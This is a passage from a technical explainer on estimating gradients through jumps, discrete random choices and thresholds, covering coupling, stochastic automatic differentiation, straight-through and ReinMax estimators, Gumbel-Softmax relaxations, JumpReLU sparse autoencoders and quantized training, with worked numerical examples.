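Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,050 draws with function values alone and nine with the correction. But the correction can also increase the variance. For H(x) − 0.2x with the same baseline, it raises the variance from 0.011 to 0.091, because the downward slope partly offsets the upward jump in each estimate and subtracting the slope removes that offset.

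The remaining variance comes mostly from jumps. For a jump of height 1 at θ, it is the same as for the plain step, including the extra 0.25/σ² for each parameter that has no effect on the jump. Curvature also adds variance, but only about 3.75c²σ² for a second derivative of c, which goes to zero as σ does. The correction therefore helps most when a function has steep slopes and its jumps are rare or small.

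Reusing the same few samples for g and for the residual introduces a small bias, which separate samples avoid. Noise in g also carries over into the corrected estimate, so the estimate can still be noisy when the contact model is steep. The function values must come from the same function that the target averages. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that smoothing each step of a simulator generally gives a different objective from smoothing the outcome of the whole run.

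### Trying both outcomes

If the jump comes from a discrete random choice, the program can list the possible outcomes, so it has no surface to search for. Two older methods use this fact, and both also work for some continuous distributions.

A *measure-valued derivative* expresses the derivative of a probability distribution as a constant times the difference between two other distributions. The program evaluates f at one sample from each distribution and multiplies the difference between the two values by the constant. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the two distributions are "always heads" and "always tails" and the constant is 1. The estimate is f(heads) − f(tails), which is exactly the derivative of the expected value of f.

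For the step example with σ = 1, the program draws a positive distance R with density r exp(−r²/2), evaluates the step at θ + R and θ − R, and multiplies the difference by 0.399. At θ = 0, the upper point always passes and the lower one always fails, so the estimate is exact again. At θ = −1, the upper point passes 61% of the time, and the estimate has a variance of 0.038. Averaging two score-function draws with the best constant baseline gives a variance of 0.091.

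The drawback is that each random choice that depends on θ needs its own pair of runs, so one complete estimate for a simulation with 200 such choices takes 400 runs. Arya and colleagues add that the method itself does nothing to keep the two runs similar after they separate, although sharing random numbers can do so for some distributions.

*Smoothed perturbation analysis* averages over part of the randomness before differentiating. Suppose a trial passes when θ + ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0, so its outcome jumps as θ varies. Given ε₁, the probability of passing is Φ(θ + ε₁), which is smooth in θ and has the derivative φ(θ + ε₁). At θ = 0 this derivative averages 0.282, the correct answer, with a variance of only 0.012. The arithmetic is the same as in boundary sampling, which also draws one variable and evaluates the density of the other where the jump occurs.

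In a simulation with discrete choices, the method produces "phantom" runs, in which one choice comes out differently from the original run. A long simulation has many possible phantoms, and a randomized version reduces computation by simulating only a few of them.

### A coupled coin flip

*Coupling* means running a random program at two parameter values with shared randomness, so that their difference has low variance. Take a coin that lands heads when a uniform random number u is below θ, and compare θ = 0.6 with θ + ε = 0.61:

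| Shared number u | Coin at 0.6 | Coin at 0.61 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Heads | Heads | 0.60 |
| 0.6 to 0.61 | Tails | Heads | 0.01 |
| 0.61 or above | Tails | Tails | 0.39 |

Shifting a parameter by a small ε changes a discrete random outcome with probability roughly proportional to ε, so a finite difference depends on sampling a rare change. Arya and colleagues make the change deliberately and weight its effect by the rate at which its probability grows with ε, a method they call stochastic automatic differentiation.

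If the coin at 0.6 lands tails, the coupled coin lands heads with probability 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, or 2.5ε, and the estimate is 2.5 × [f(heads) − f(tails)]. If the first coin lands heads, so does the other, and the estimate is 0. Tails comes up 40% of the time, so the average estimate is f(heads) − f(tails), which is the true derivative. The estimate uses only the rate 1/(1 − θ) = 2.5, so there is no need to choose a value for ε.

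On a single coin, this method does not improve on the plain score-function estimator. With heads worth 1 and tails 0, its variance is 1.5, compared with 0.67 for the score-function estimate. It helps when a program makes many random choices. Suppose a program counts the heads in ten such flips and gets six. Each of the four tails could become heads at a rate of 2.5, so the count could rise from 6 to 7 at a total rate of 10. The estimate is therefore 10, which equals the true derivative, and the estimator's variance is 15. The score-function estimator has a variance of about 1,580 without a baseline and 182 with the mean as the baseline. Arya and colleagues show that for n flips the variance of their estimator grows in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the score-function estimator without a baseline.

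### From one coin to a whole program

To differentiate a longer program, the software tracks the ordinary value, its pathwise derivative, and an alternative value with the rate at which it would occur. The rest of the program then acts on both the ordinary and the alternative value.

The probability of two independent changes at once is proportional to ε², which is negligible in the limit. The program therefore needs to track only one initial change at a time, so the number of alternatives grows in proportion to the number of random choices instead of doubling with each one.

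Even so, following every alternative would be slow. *Pruning* keeps one, chosen at random in proportion to its rate, and gives it the sum of all the rates. In an example from Arya and colleagues, one change would add 2 to the result at a rate of 10, and another would add 3 at a rate of 2.5. The program keeps the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and gives the one it keeps a rate of 12.5. The average is 12.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) = 27.5, the same as 10 × 2 + 2.5 × 3.

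Arya and colleagues tested this on a random version of the Game of Life, in which cells on a board live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. On a 25 × 25 board, they differentiated the expected number of living cells after ten steps with respect to the initial density, and the result agreed with finite differences. The program uses cell counts as array indices, so replacing whole numbers with fractions would not have worked.

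The software handles one direction of parameter change per pass. For many parameters, it usually takes less computation to work backwards from the output, as neural-network training does. Arya and colleagues make this possible by replacing "a change of 1 with probability 2.5ε" with "a certain change of 2.5ε". The estimate stays unbiased if the rest of the calculation is linear between the original and alternative values, but can be biased otherwise. The straight-through estimator, a biased shortcut common in neural networks, is a special case of this method. For the cube of a geometric random variable with success probability 0.01, the bias was below 0.5%.

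### GradInf and the queue

*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) separates the design of a coupling from the calculation that follows it. Its main example is a queue of packets with 25 routers and an arrival rate θ = 15. At each event, a packet joins with probability θ/(θ + m), where m is the smaller of 25 and the queue length, and otherwise one leaves. The goal is the derivative of the expected queue length after n events.

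Two coupled queues, A and B, have arrival rates θ and θ + ε. Both start empty and use the same uniform random number at each event, so they normally move together. Occasionally, the number falls in the narrow gap between their arrival probabilities. A then loses a packet while B gains one, which puts B two packets ahead.

GradInf factorizes the problem by first drawing A's whole path and then finding the distribution of B given that path. Ordinary sampling of B would be wasteful because B almost always equals A when ε is tiny.

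With this coupling, B can only be level with A or two packets ahead, so the program needs to track only one number, the rate at which B is ahead. Suppose the queues are level at length 10 and A loses a packet. The rate at which B gains one instead is 1/(15 + 10) = 0.04. Suppose A then gains a packet, going from 9 to 10. If B was ahead at 11, it is slightly less likely to gain one, and loses one instead with probability 2/26. That would close the gap, so the rate falls to 0.04 × 24/26 = 0.037. The program continues in this way to the end and multiplies the final rate by 2 to get the gradient estimate.

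This calculation uses *variable elimination*, which sums over the possible values of a random quantity instead of sampling them. For one path of 50 events, the final rate was 0.39, so the estimate was twice that, 0.78. Sampling four versions of B instead gave an estimate of 0.83, because the queues separated at a total rate of 0.83 and B was still ahead at the end in two of the four. Ordinary automatic differentiation can compute the rate because none of the remaining random choices depends on ε.

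After 200 events, variable elimination had 110 times less variance than existing estimators. Each estimate took longer to compute, which reduced the gain to 16 times after accounting for running time. The other two studies used *sequential Monte Carlo*, which follows a set of weighted sample paths and repeatedly favours the more useful ones.

| Study | Estimators used for comparison | Gain after allowing for running time |
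|---|---|---|
| Queue, 200 events | Score function with and without a baseline; randomized phantoms | 16 times |
| Option price, one year, sensitivity to the interest rate | Score function with a baseline; phantoms | 11 times |
| Gene activity, four reaction rates | Score function with a baseline | 20 to 370 times |

The gain was 370 for only one of the four reaction rates, and 67, 61 and 20 for the others. Even so, with the same computing budget, optimization with the new estimator matched the observed molecule counts with a relative squared error of 0.1%, compared with 26% for the score-function estimator.

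Coupling alone may not be enough. In the option study, phantom runs did only slightly better than the score function with a baseline, and most of the gain came from the better inference method.

### Where these corrections fail

Coupling helps only while the two runs stay similar. In the queue, the gap between them never exceeds two packets and often closes, but in a chaotic simulation, one changed choice can alter everything that follows. Suppose changes occur at a total rate of 10. If every change adds 1 to the result, the estimate is always 10. If the changed run is instead unrelated to the original, and results have a standard deviation of 5, the difference between the runs has a variance of 50 and the estimate has a variance of about 5,000.

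Runs can also diverge when one of them draws an extra random number. That run then uses every later draw for a different purpose, unless the programmer assigns random numbers to purposes in advance. Loops of unpredictable length make this worse, and GradInf does not support unbounded recursion, which simulations of particle showers use.

The variance also rises when many changes are possible at once, because pruning follows only one of them. If B₁ and B₂ are independent counts of heads in n flips, the variance of each count's derivative estimate grows with n. For B₁ + 2B₂, the variance of the estimate grows with n², because pruning chooses randomly between adding 1 and adding 2.

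Neither GradInf nor stochastic automatic differentiation handles a jump that occurs when a continuous random value crosses a threshold. If the program uses the value only for that test, the user can replace the test with a coin flip, which in the step example would land heads with probability Φ(θ/σ). If later steps also use the value, the flip has to stay consistent with it, which again requires finding the boundary.

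Most of these methods also need access to the code. Teg and GradInf transform the source program, stochastic automatic differentiation replaces its basic operations, and a phantom run has to change one choice while keeping the others the same. The corrected smoothing estimator needs only values and slopes, but a closed simulator or a physical robot may supply only values. In that case, the user has to use score-function estimates or finite differences.

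## Replacing the derivative of a discrete choice or threshold

A neural network may contain millions of thresholds or rounded weights, and rerunning it with the other outcome for each one would take far too long. Researchers therefore often accept some bias in return for a gradient that needs one forward and one backward pass. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the parameters.

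*Relaxation* replaces the discrete value with a continuous one. The network passes on a blend of three options, such as (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), instead of choosing the second with (0, 1, 0), and every later calculation uses the blend. *Substitution* keeps the hard choice in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the true derivative, which is zero and therefore useless, with the derivative of a smooth function.

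A relaxed network is differentiable, so its gradient is that of an actual objective, the relaxed network's average loss. A substituted gradient mixes the value of one function with the slope of another, so it may not be the gradient of any objective.

Programmers can write a substitution in one line:

output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft).

Here stopgrad makes the software treat its argument as a constant when differentiating. The two soft terms cancel in the value, leaving the hard term, but only the first soft term contributes a derivative. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this line to simulate chemical reactions one at a time. The simulated paths have exactly the same distribution as a standard simulator's, and the gradients, though biased, were good enough to fit parameters.

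The best-known substitution is the *straight-through estimator*. Its simplest version backpropagates through a threshold as if the output equalled the input. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) traces the idea to the perceptron, a single-layer network from 1958. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). In spiking networks, where a neuron fires once its accumulated input crosses a threshold, researchers call the replacement derivative a *surrogate gradient*. It is usually a bump centred on the threshold, so a neuron that nearly fired receives a large gradient and one far from firing almost none.

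### A coin that ends up in the wrong place

Let b equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when b = 1 and 0.2025 when b = 0, so the expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.10p. Its derivative with respect to p is 0.10 everywhere, so the best choice is p = 0.

The straight-through estimator differentiates the loss with respect to b and treats the result as the derivative with respect to p. The slope 2(b − 0.45) is 1.10 for heads and −0.90 for tails, which averages

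1.10p − 0.90(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45).

At p = 0.5 this equals 0.10, the correct answer. As p falls, the average shrinks to zero at p = 0.45, where gradient descent stops. The expected loss there is 0.2475, compared with the minimum of 0.2025 at p = 0. An optimizer that starts below p = 0.45 moves up to it, away from the minimum.

The slope 2(p − 0.45) is the exact derivative of (p − 0.45)², which would be the loss if the coin's outcome were always p, a value the real coin can never take.

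Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased but wrote that it has the right sign for a single layer. That is true if the loss only rises or only falls between 0 and 1. In this example the loss falls and then rises, and the estimator's average has the wrong sign for any p below 0.45.

### Averaging the slopes at both ends

The true derivative is the difference between the two losses, f(1) − f(0). Straight-through estimates this difference by extrapolating linearly from the sampled outcome, using the slope of f there. Averaging the slopes at 0 and 1 gives (1.10 − 0.90)/2 = 0.10, which is exact because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate.

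Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, generalize both calculations to any number of categories. They prove that the straight-through estimator matches Euler's method, which uses the slope at the starting point. They also build an estimator, ReinMax, on Heun's method, which averages the slopes at the start and end.

A single run supplies the slope only at the outcome that occurred. ReinMax makes up for this by weighting. For the coin, it multiplies the slope by 1/(2p) after heads and by 1/(2(1 − p)) after tails. Each end then contributes half its slope on average, however rarely it comes up. At p = 0.2, the estimators compare as follows:

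| Estimator | Mean (true value 0.10) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| ReinMax | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| Score function, no baseline | 0.10 | 0.50 |

On one coin, the score-function estimator is the best of the three. Using slopes helps when there are many coins, because the slope with respect to one coin does not depend on how the others land. Suppose the loss is the average over L such coins, all with p = 0.5. The standard deviation of the ReinMax estimate for one coin is 10 times the true gradient for any L. For the score-function estimate with the average loss as its baseline, the ratio is about √L, or 32 for 1,000 coins.

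The experiments of Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained 128 of these coins together, and ReinMax came close to the optimum while straight-through did poorly. They also trained variational autoencoders with discrete codes on handwritten digits. These networks compress an image into a hidden code and reconstruct the image from it. The final training loss, averaged over six designs, was 116.7 with straight-through and 103.2 with ReinMax. Unbiased estimators did better on simpler problems, with few discrete variables or large batches.

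Straight-through sometimes scores close to ReinMax. On ListOps, where a network must work out the structure of nested arithmetic expressions, straight-through scored 66.3% and ReinMax 68.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between ReinMax runs.

ReinMax's lower bias comes with higher variance. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for its estimates on a small autoencoder, against 2.7 for straight-through, a sevenfold difference in variance. They traced the extra noise to the term that depends on the sampled category. Replacing that category with the most probable one reduced the standard deviation to 2.9 but added so much bias that the estimator no longer worked in practice. Their two improved versions instead average over some of the randomness, and both trained autoencoders better than ReinMax did.

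### Which functions an estimator gets right

No weighting of slopes gives the correct derivative for every loss. For example, the loss f(b) = (1 − cos πb)/2 is 0 for tails (b = 0) and 1 for heads (b = 1), and its slope is 0 at both points. If heads has probability p, the expected loss is p and its derivative is 1, but any weighting of the observed slopes gives 0. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves the same for discrete distributions in general, using a narrow bump around one possible value.

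They therefore ask for less. An estimator of the form w(Z)f′(Z), where Z is the discrete sample and w a weight, has *order D* if it is unbiased for every polynomial f of degree up to D. Straight-through has order 1 and ReinMax order 2. For a chosen D, the weight has to satisfy D equations,

E[w(Z) Z^(d−1)] = (1/d) × (derivative of E[Z^d]), for d = 1, …, D.

Many weights satisfy these conditions. He and Wu choose the one with the smallest mean square, which also has the lowest variance, and call the result Fini-D. They derive it separately for each distribution, usually as a short formula. For a Poisson count Z with mean λ, the Fini-2 weight for the derivative with respect to log λ is (Z + λ)/2.

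This weight follows from the idea used for the coin. The derivative of E[f(Z)] with respect to log λ is λE[f(Z + 1) − f(Z)]. The average of the slopes of f at Z and Z + 1 approximates the difference f(Z + 1) − f(Z). The Poisson identity λE[g(Z + 1)] = E[Z g(Z)], with g as the slope of f, then removes the need to evaluate the slope at Z + 1.

With λ = 2, the average estimates are:

| Function | True derivative | Order 1 (w = λ) | Fini-2 | Fini-3 |
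|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z² | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Z³ | 50 | 36 | 51 | 50 |

For functions that aren't polynomials, He and Wu bound the bias by

max |f^(D+1)| × [ √m_2D × ‖w‖ / D! + √m_2D+2 × ‖s‖ / (D + 1)! ].

The first factor is the largest value of the lowest-order derivative that the estimator doesn't match. Inside the bracket, m_k is the average of |Z − a|^k for any fixed point a, s is the score, and ‖·‖ is the root mean square. The bias is therefore small if f is close to a low-degree polynomial over the range of likely counts. The bound can be very loose. For Fini-2 and Z³ in the table, the bound is about 45 with a = 2, but the actual bias is 1.

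Raising the order also increases the variance of the weight when counts are rare. As λ goes to zero, the variance of the Fini-2 weight, λ/4, goes to zero, but the variance of the Fini-4 weight contains the term 1/(96λ), which grows without limit.

He and Wu compared Fini-3 with ReinMax and with EAT-cubic, a relaxation designed for Poisson counts. The first four rows below give a lower bound on the log-probability of the training data, where higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

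| Task | Fini-3 | EAT-cubic | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −118.6 | −120.1 | −125.9 |
| Clothing images | −252.0 | −253.0 | −260.6 |
| Handwritten characters | −129.4 | −130.8 | −140.1 |
| Newsgroup topics | −179.3 | −180.9 | −191.3 |
| Newsgroup topics, perplexity | 660.7 | 664.6 | 638.1 |

ReinMax does worst on every measure of fit except perplexity. He and Wu checked the perplexity result against a low-variance unbiased estimator and suspect that ReinMax's bias happened to favour that measure. The comparison also puts ReinMax at a disadvantage because it works with categories and has to treat each possible count as a separate category. This alone adds λ²/2 to the variance of its weight, so at λ = 10 the variance is 52.5 instead of 2.5.

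On a model of nerve signals fitted to synthetic data, Fini-2, Fini-3 and EAT-cubic finished within 0.02 of one another, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. But Fini has no temperature to tune and was the fastest method on every benchmark. On one autoencoder, an epoch took 0.31 seconds with Fini-2 and 1.14 seconds with ReinMax.

Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, also looked for estimators with the lowest variance under limits on the bias, for categorical and integer variables. Their strictest version coincides with Fini-2 for categorical variables. According to He and Wu, its theoretically lower variance does not consistently give better results than ReinMax.

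### Softening the choice

Relaxation starts from a sampling method that assigns each category i a number θ_i, adds independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each number, and chooses the category with the largest total. This selects category i with probability proportional to exp(θ_i). All the randomness is in noise that doesn't depend on θ, as in a pathwise estimator, but the chosen category still changes abruptly as θ varies.

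The *Gumbel-Softmax* relaxation replaces that step with a softmax, which gives category i a share proportional to exp((θ_i + G_i)/τ), where G_i is the noise. When the *temperature* τ is high, the shares are nearly equal, and as τ goes to zero the largest share approaches 1. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2021), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, point out that the resulting gradient is unbiased for the relaxed loss but biased for the original one.

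In the coin example, lowering τ reduces bias but increases variance. The relaxed coin can take values near 0.45, where the loss is lowest, so at τ = 0.2 the relaxed loss has its minimum near p = 0.23 instead of the correct p = 0. The minimum moves to p = 0 only at τ = 0.1 or below. At those values the relaxed coin is almost a step function, so most draws have a slope near zero and a few have a very large one. At p = 0.5, the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly 0.14/τ, or 1.4 at τ = 0.1 and 14 at τ = 0.01, compared with 1 for straight-through.

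A relaxation also requires a loss that makes sense for blends of the options. A program can't process a sentence using 70% of one parse tree and 30% of another. Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax is a hybrid for such cases. It uses the hard choice in the forward pass and differentiates the softmax of the same noisy totals in the backward pass.

Lower temperatures tend to reduce the hybrid's bias too, but they can severely degrade training. On the shortest ListOps expressions, Paulus and colleagues measured an accuracy of 65.8% at τ = 1, 59.3% at τ = 0.1 and 38.8% at τ = 0.01. Many different noise values lead to the same choice, so their remedy is to make the choice once, draw ten sets of noise consistent with it, and average the backward derivatives. This reduces the gradient's variance without changing its mean or requiring extra evaluations of the loss. With this method, accuracy was between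 66.4% and 66.9% at all three temperatures. On the longest expressions, averaging over ten sets made no difference at τ = 1.

This advice about temperature doesn't apply to the other estimators. Liu and colleagues found that plain straight-through and ReinMax work best with τ at 1 or above. The bias of these two estimators comes from extrapolating slopes, and a low temperature does not correct it.

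### Using the relaxation without its bias

A relaxed loss can also reduce the noise of a score-function estimate without replacing the original loss, because the two losses are strongly correlated. Subtracting a correlated quantity, called a *control variate*, from a noisy estimate and adding back its mean reduces the noise without changing the average. If the correlation is 0.9 and the control variate is scaled by the best multiplier, the variance drops to 19% of its original value.

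Tucker and colleagues applied this to discrete variables in 2017 with an estimator called REBAR, which works as follows:

1. Draw noise, and let D be the hard choice and S the softened one.
2. Draw fresh noise consistent with D, and let S̃ be the softened choice it gives.
3. Compute [f(D) − ηf(S̃)] × ∇log p(D) + η∇f(S) − η∇f(S̃), where η sets how much of the control variate to use.

Without the terms in η, this is the ordinary score-function estimator. The averages of f(S̃)∇log p(D) + ∇f(S̃) and of ∇f(S) both equal the gradient of the relaxed loss. The terms in η therefore cancel on average at any temperature, so a poor relaxation increases the variance but adds no bias.

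RELAX, which Grathwohl and colleagues published the following year, replaces the relaxed loss in these formulas with a neural network trained to minimize the variance. The original loss can then be a black box that accepts only hard choices.

Removing the bias did not always produce a better model. Liu and colleagues compared the biased ReinMax estimator with published results for the unbiased RELAX on autoencoders with binary codes, allowing three evaluations per step. The training loss was 97.8 with ReinMax and 102.0 with RELAX on handwritten digits, and 107.5 against 115.7 on handwritten characters. By contrast, *MuProp* (2015) reports that its unbiased estimator clearly outperformed straight-through on some tasks. These results are consistent, because straight-through is more biased than ReinMax.

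### Learning a threshold

For a threshold applied to continuous data, one can choose a backward rule that estimates the right quantity. The clearest example is the training of *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize.

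In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give each feature its own threshold θ. A feature is active with strength z if its input z exceeds θ, and otherwise its strength is 0. They call this function JumpReLU. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature.

As with the step function, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is zero for any single piece of text. The derivative of the average loss over all text is

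(average of I for inputs exactly at the threshold − λ) × p(θ),

where p is the density of z and I is the increase in reconstruction error from dropping the feature. This is the boundary term. If dropping the feature adds 0.3 to the error and saves a penalty of 0.5, and the density is 0.054, the derivative is −0.2 × 0.054 = −0.011. The loss falls as θ rises, so the threshold should go up.

To estimate the density, the backward rule assigns each jump a slope within a window of width ε around the threshold. Only inputs inside the window contribute, each in proportion to 1/ε. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging this assigned derivative over a batch gives exactly a *kernel density estimate* of the formula above. Kernel density estimation is a standard statistical method that counts the data points near a value.

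The width ε, or *bandwidth*, trades bias for variance. Suppose z has a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 2, where the density is 0.0540. A batch of 4,096 inputs gives:

| ε | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0606 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.0541 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0540 | 0.036 |

With ε = 0.01, only about two inputs per batch fall inside the window. A smaller ε and more data can make this estimate arbitrarily accurate, unlike the straight-through estimate for the coin.

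Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the model's activations to a standard size and used a window 0.001 wide. The window's shape made little difference. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. For a given number of active features, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as faithfully as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and more faithfully than another thresholding design. Human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. The researchers called JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it avoids the sorting that TopK requires.

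McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) still used the estimator in *Gemma Scope 2*, with the same bandwidth of 0.001, to train JumpReLU autoencoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They changed the penalty to pull the number of active features towards a target, and used the same backward rule to discourage features that are active too often. According to the release announcement, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has since given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

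Learned thresholds can miss a target number of active features when conditions change. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment that set a target of 256 active features and added noise to the inputs during training. At the two highest noise levels, the networks ended with 122 and 203 active features, because noise pushed inputs below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. TopK can't miss the target in this way because it fixes the number of active features.

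### Rounded weights and spikes

*Quantized* networks store each weight in a few bits to save memory and computation. To train one, programmers usually keep a higher-precision copy w of each weight, round w in the forward pass, and use the straight-through estimator in the backward pass, updating w with the gradient for the rounded weight.

The problem in the coin example also occurs without randomness. Let q be w rounded to 0 or 1, with loss (q − 0.45)². When w is below 0.5, q is 0 and the straight-through slope is −0.90, so w rises. Once w passes 0.5, q becomes 1 and the slope is 1.10, so w falls back. w ends up hovering around 0.5, while q keeps flipping and equals 1 about 45% of the time. The final value of q depends on when training stops, even though q = 0 always has the lower loss. *JacQuant* (Yi, Vivekraja and colleagues, 2026) describes straight-through training as often brittle near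 such boundaries and proposes learning the backward derivative instead.

Designing a more elaborate derivative by hand may not help much. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) proves that for small learning rates, a large class of replacement derivatives for rounding is equivalent to the straight-through estimator with different initial weights and a different learning rate. This suggests that correcting the remaining bias requires information from outside the backward pass. In *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, Yang and Aamodt get this information by comparing loss values at perturbed weights. They consider straight-through gradients high-quality despite the bias, and use them to guide the perturbations, which would require a lot of computation on their own.

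A network can also be trained without a backward pass. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) presents PolyStep, which divides the parameters into small blocks. For a block of eight parameters, it evaluates the loss at nine points around the current position and moves towards their weighted average, giving more weight to points with lower loss.

The distance to those points matters as much as the smoothing width did earlier. Le compared the loss at pairs of nearby points in a network with 8-bit weights. The losses were identical for 99.5% of pairs that were 0.00001 apart, because no weight had crossed a rounding boundary, but for only 0.04% of pairs that were 0.001 apart.

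On handwritten digits, a spiking network with hard thresholds reached 93.0% accuracy with PolyStep and 79.6% with the best competing method that used only loss values. That method did not use a surrogate gradient, so the result doesn't show that surrogates are inferior. PolyStep's number of evaluations per step also grows in proportion to the number of parameters searched, and a network with 4.2 million parameters stayed close to chance accuracy.

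### A gradient of what?

Paulus and colleagues note that straight-through estimators "are not known to be unbiased estimators of any gradient". For example, let b₁ and b₂ be independent coin flips that equal 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be b₁²b₂. Since b₁² = b₁, the expected loss is p₁p₂ and its gradient is (p₂, p₁). The straight-through estimator has mean (2p₁p₂, p₁), so its first component is generally biased.

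For any smooth objective, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the derivative of the gradient's first component with respect to p₂ must equal the derivative of its second component with respect to p₁. Here they are 2p₁ and 1, which agree only at p₁ = 0.5, so no objective has this gradient. The usual guarantees for gradient descent therefore don't apply, because they rely on an objective that falls at each small step.

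*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) gives the partial answer that straight-through is unbiased for a first-order approximation of the true gradient. An approximate gradient can be useful even if it isn't the gradient of any function, as long as it points in roughly the right direction. The straight-through gradient does this in the two-coin example, because neither component ever has the wrong sign. Applying ReinMax to each coin recovers the exact gradient.

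JumpReLU training also doesn't follow the gradient of a single objective. Changing the weights that produce z would move inputs across the threshold, as changing θ does, and so change the number of active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues deliberately omit this effect from the gradient, so the penalty trains only the thresholds, and only the reconstruction loss trains the other weights. The method works well even though it follows the full gradient for only some of its parameters.

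How much the loss curves between neighbouring discrete values matters more than whether an objective exists. Straight-through replaces the difference f(q + Δ) − f(q) with Δf′(q). The error is about Δ²f″/2, so the error relative to the difference shrinks in proportion to Δ. The values of an 8-bit weight are closely spaced, so the slope at one value is a good estimate of how the loss changes on the way to the next. The coin's two values are 1 apart, and the slope rises from −0.90 to 1.10 between them, while the loss changes by only 0.10. Straight-through is therefore a reasonable default for fine rounding but risky for binary choices whose two outcomes have similar losses.

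Substitution uses the real network in the forward pass, so the training loss is the real loss. If a run has stopped in the wrong place, trying a few changes can therefore reveal a lower loss. In the coin example, two evaluations, at b = 0 and b = 1, are enough to show that 0 is better. Relaxation lacks this safeguard because the relaxed network's loss can keep falling while the hard network gets no better, so one has to test the hard network separately.

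## Combining pathwise and score-function estimates

Pathwise estimates miss jumps, and score-function estimates are often noisy. A weighted average of the two could be accurate everywhere if it gave most of the weight to the pathwise estimate in smooth regions and to the score-function estimate near jumps. The obvious way to set the weights is to compare the variances of the two estimates within a batch of samples. This works well for some steep functions but fails badly for others.

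### A ramp that looks flat

When a sliding object reverses direction, the friction on it abruptly reverses too, and simulators often replace this jump with a steep line. Suh and colleagues note that steeper lines tend to give more realistic motion.

In the step example, the equivalent replacement is a ramp of width ν centred on 0. It equals 0 below −ν/2 and 1 above ν/2, and rises with slope 1/ν in between. The ramp is continuous, so the pathwise estimator is unbiased. At θ = 0 and σ = 1, a draw lands on a narrow ramp with probability 0.399ν and gives an estimate of 1/ν, so the average is 0.399.

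With ν = 0.01, a draw lands on the ramp with probability 0.004 and gives an estimate of 100. Every other draw gives 0. The variance is about 40. But a batch of 100 draws misses the ramp with probability 0.67, and then both the estimated gradient and the sample variance are 0. Most of the remaining batches contain a single hit and give an estimate of 1, which is 2.5 times the correct value.

This is empirical bias, which also arises when success is rare. Suh and colleagues define a random estimate as empirically biased if some event has probability at least 1 − β, the estimate stays within S of its average given that event, and that average is at least Δ from the true mean. For the ramp, the event is a miss, with β = 0.004, Δ = 0.399 and S = 0.

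An estimate like this must have a large variance when β is small. If the common cases average Δ below the true mean, the rare ones have to average Δ(1 − β)/β above it to compensate. Weighting the squared deviations of the two groups by their probabilities gives

variance ≥ (1 − β)Δ² + β[Δ(1 − β)/β]² = Δ²(1 − β)/β.

For the ramp, the right-hand side equals the exact variance, 39.7. Nearly all of this variance comes from 0.4% of draws, and most batches contain none of them.

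| Ramp width ν | Mean of pathwise estimate | True variance | Batches of 100 that miss the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.24 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.399 | 3.8 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.399 | 39.7 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.399 | 399 | 96% |
| 0 (the step) | 0 | 0 | All |

As the ramp narrows, the pathwise estimator's true variance grows without limit, but a typical batch looks more and more like one from the step. The estimator is biased in the strict sense only for the step, and more draws never remove that bias, though they eventually remove the empirical bias on the ramp. For ν = 0.01, the pathwise estimator needs about 25,000 draws to bring its standard error down to a tenth of the gradient, while the score-function estimator with a baseline of 1/2 needs 57.

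Rounding off an obstacle has the same effect as replacing a step with a ramp. Suh and colleagues put a dome on top of the wall in their ball-throwing example, which makes the distance a continuous function of the throw. The distance changes very steeply for the few throws that hit the dome, and the gradients at the other throws don't reflect this.

### Chaos

Long simulations can also give pathwise estimates an enormous variance, for a different reason. Suppose the state of a system evolves as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, θ) for T steps, and the loss depends on the final state. Let J_t be the *Jacobian* at step t, the matrix of partial derivatives of s_t with respect to s_{t−1}. By the chain rule, the effect of θ at step k enters the gradient through the product

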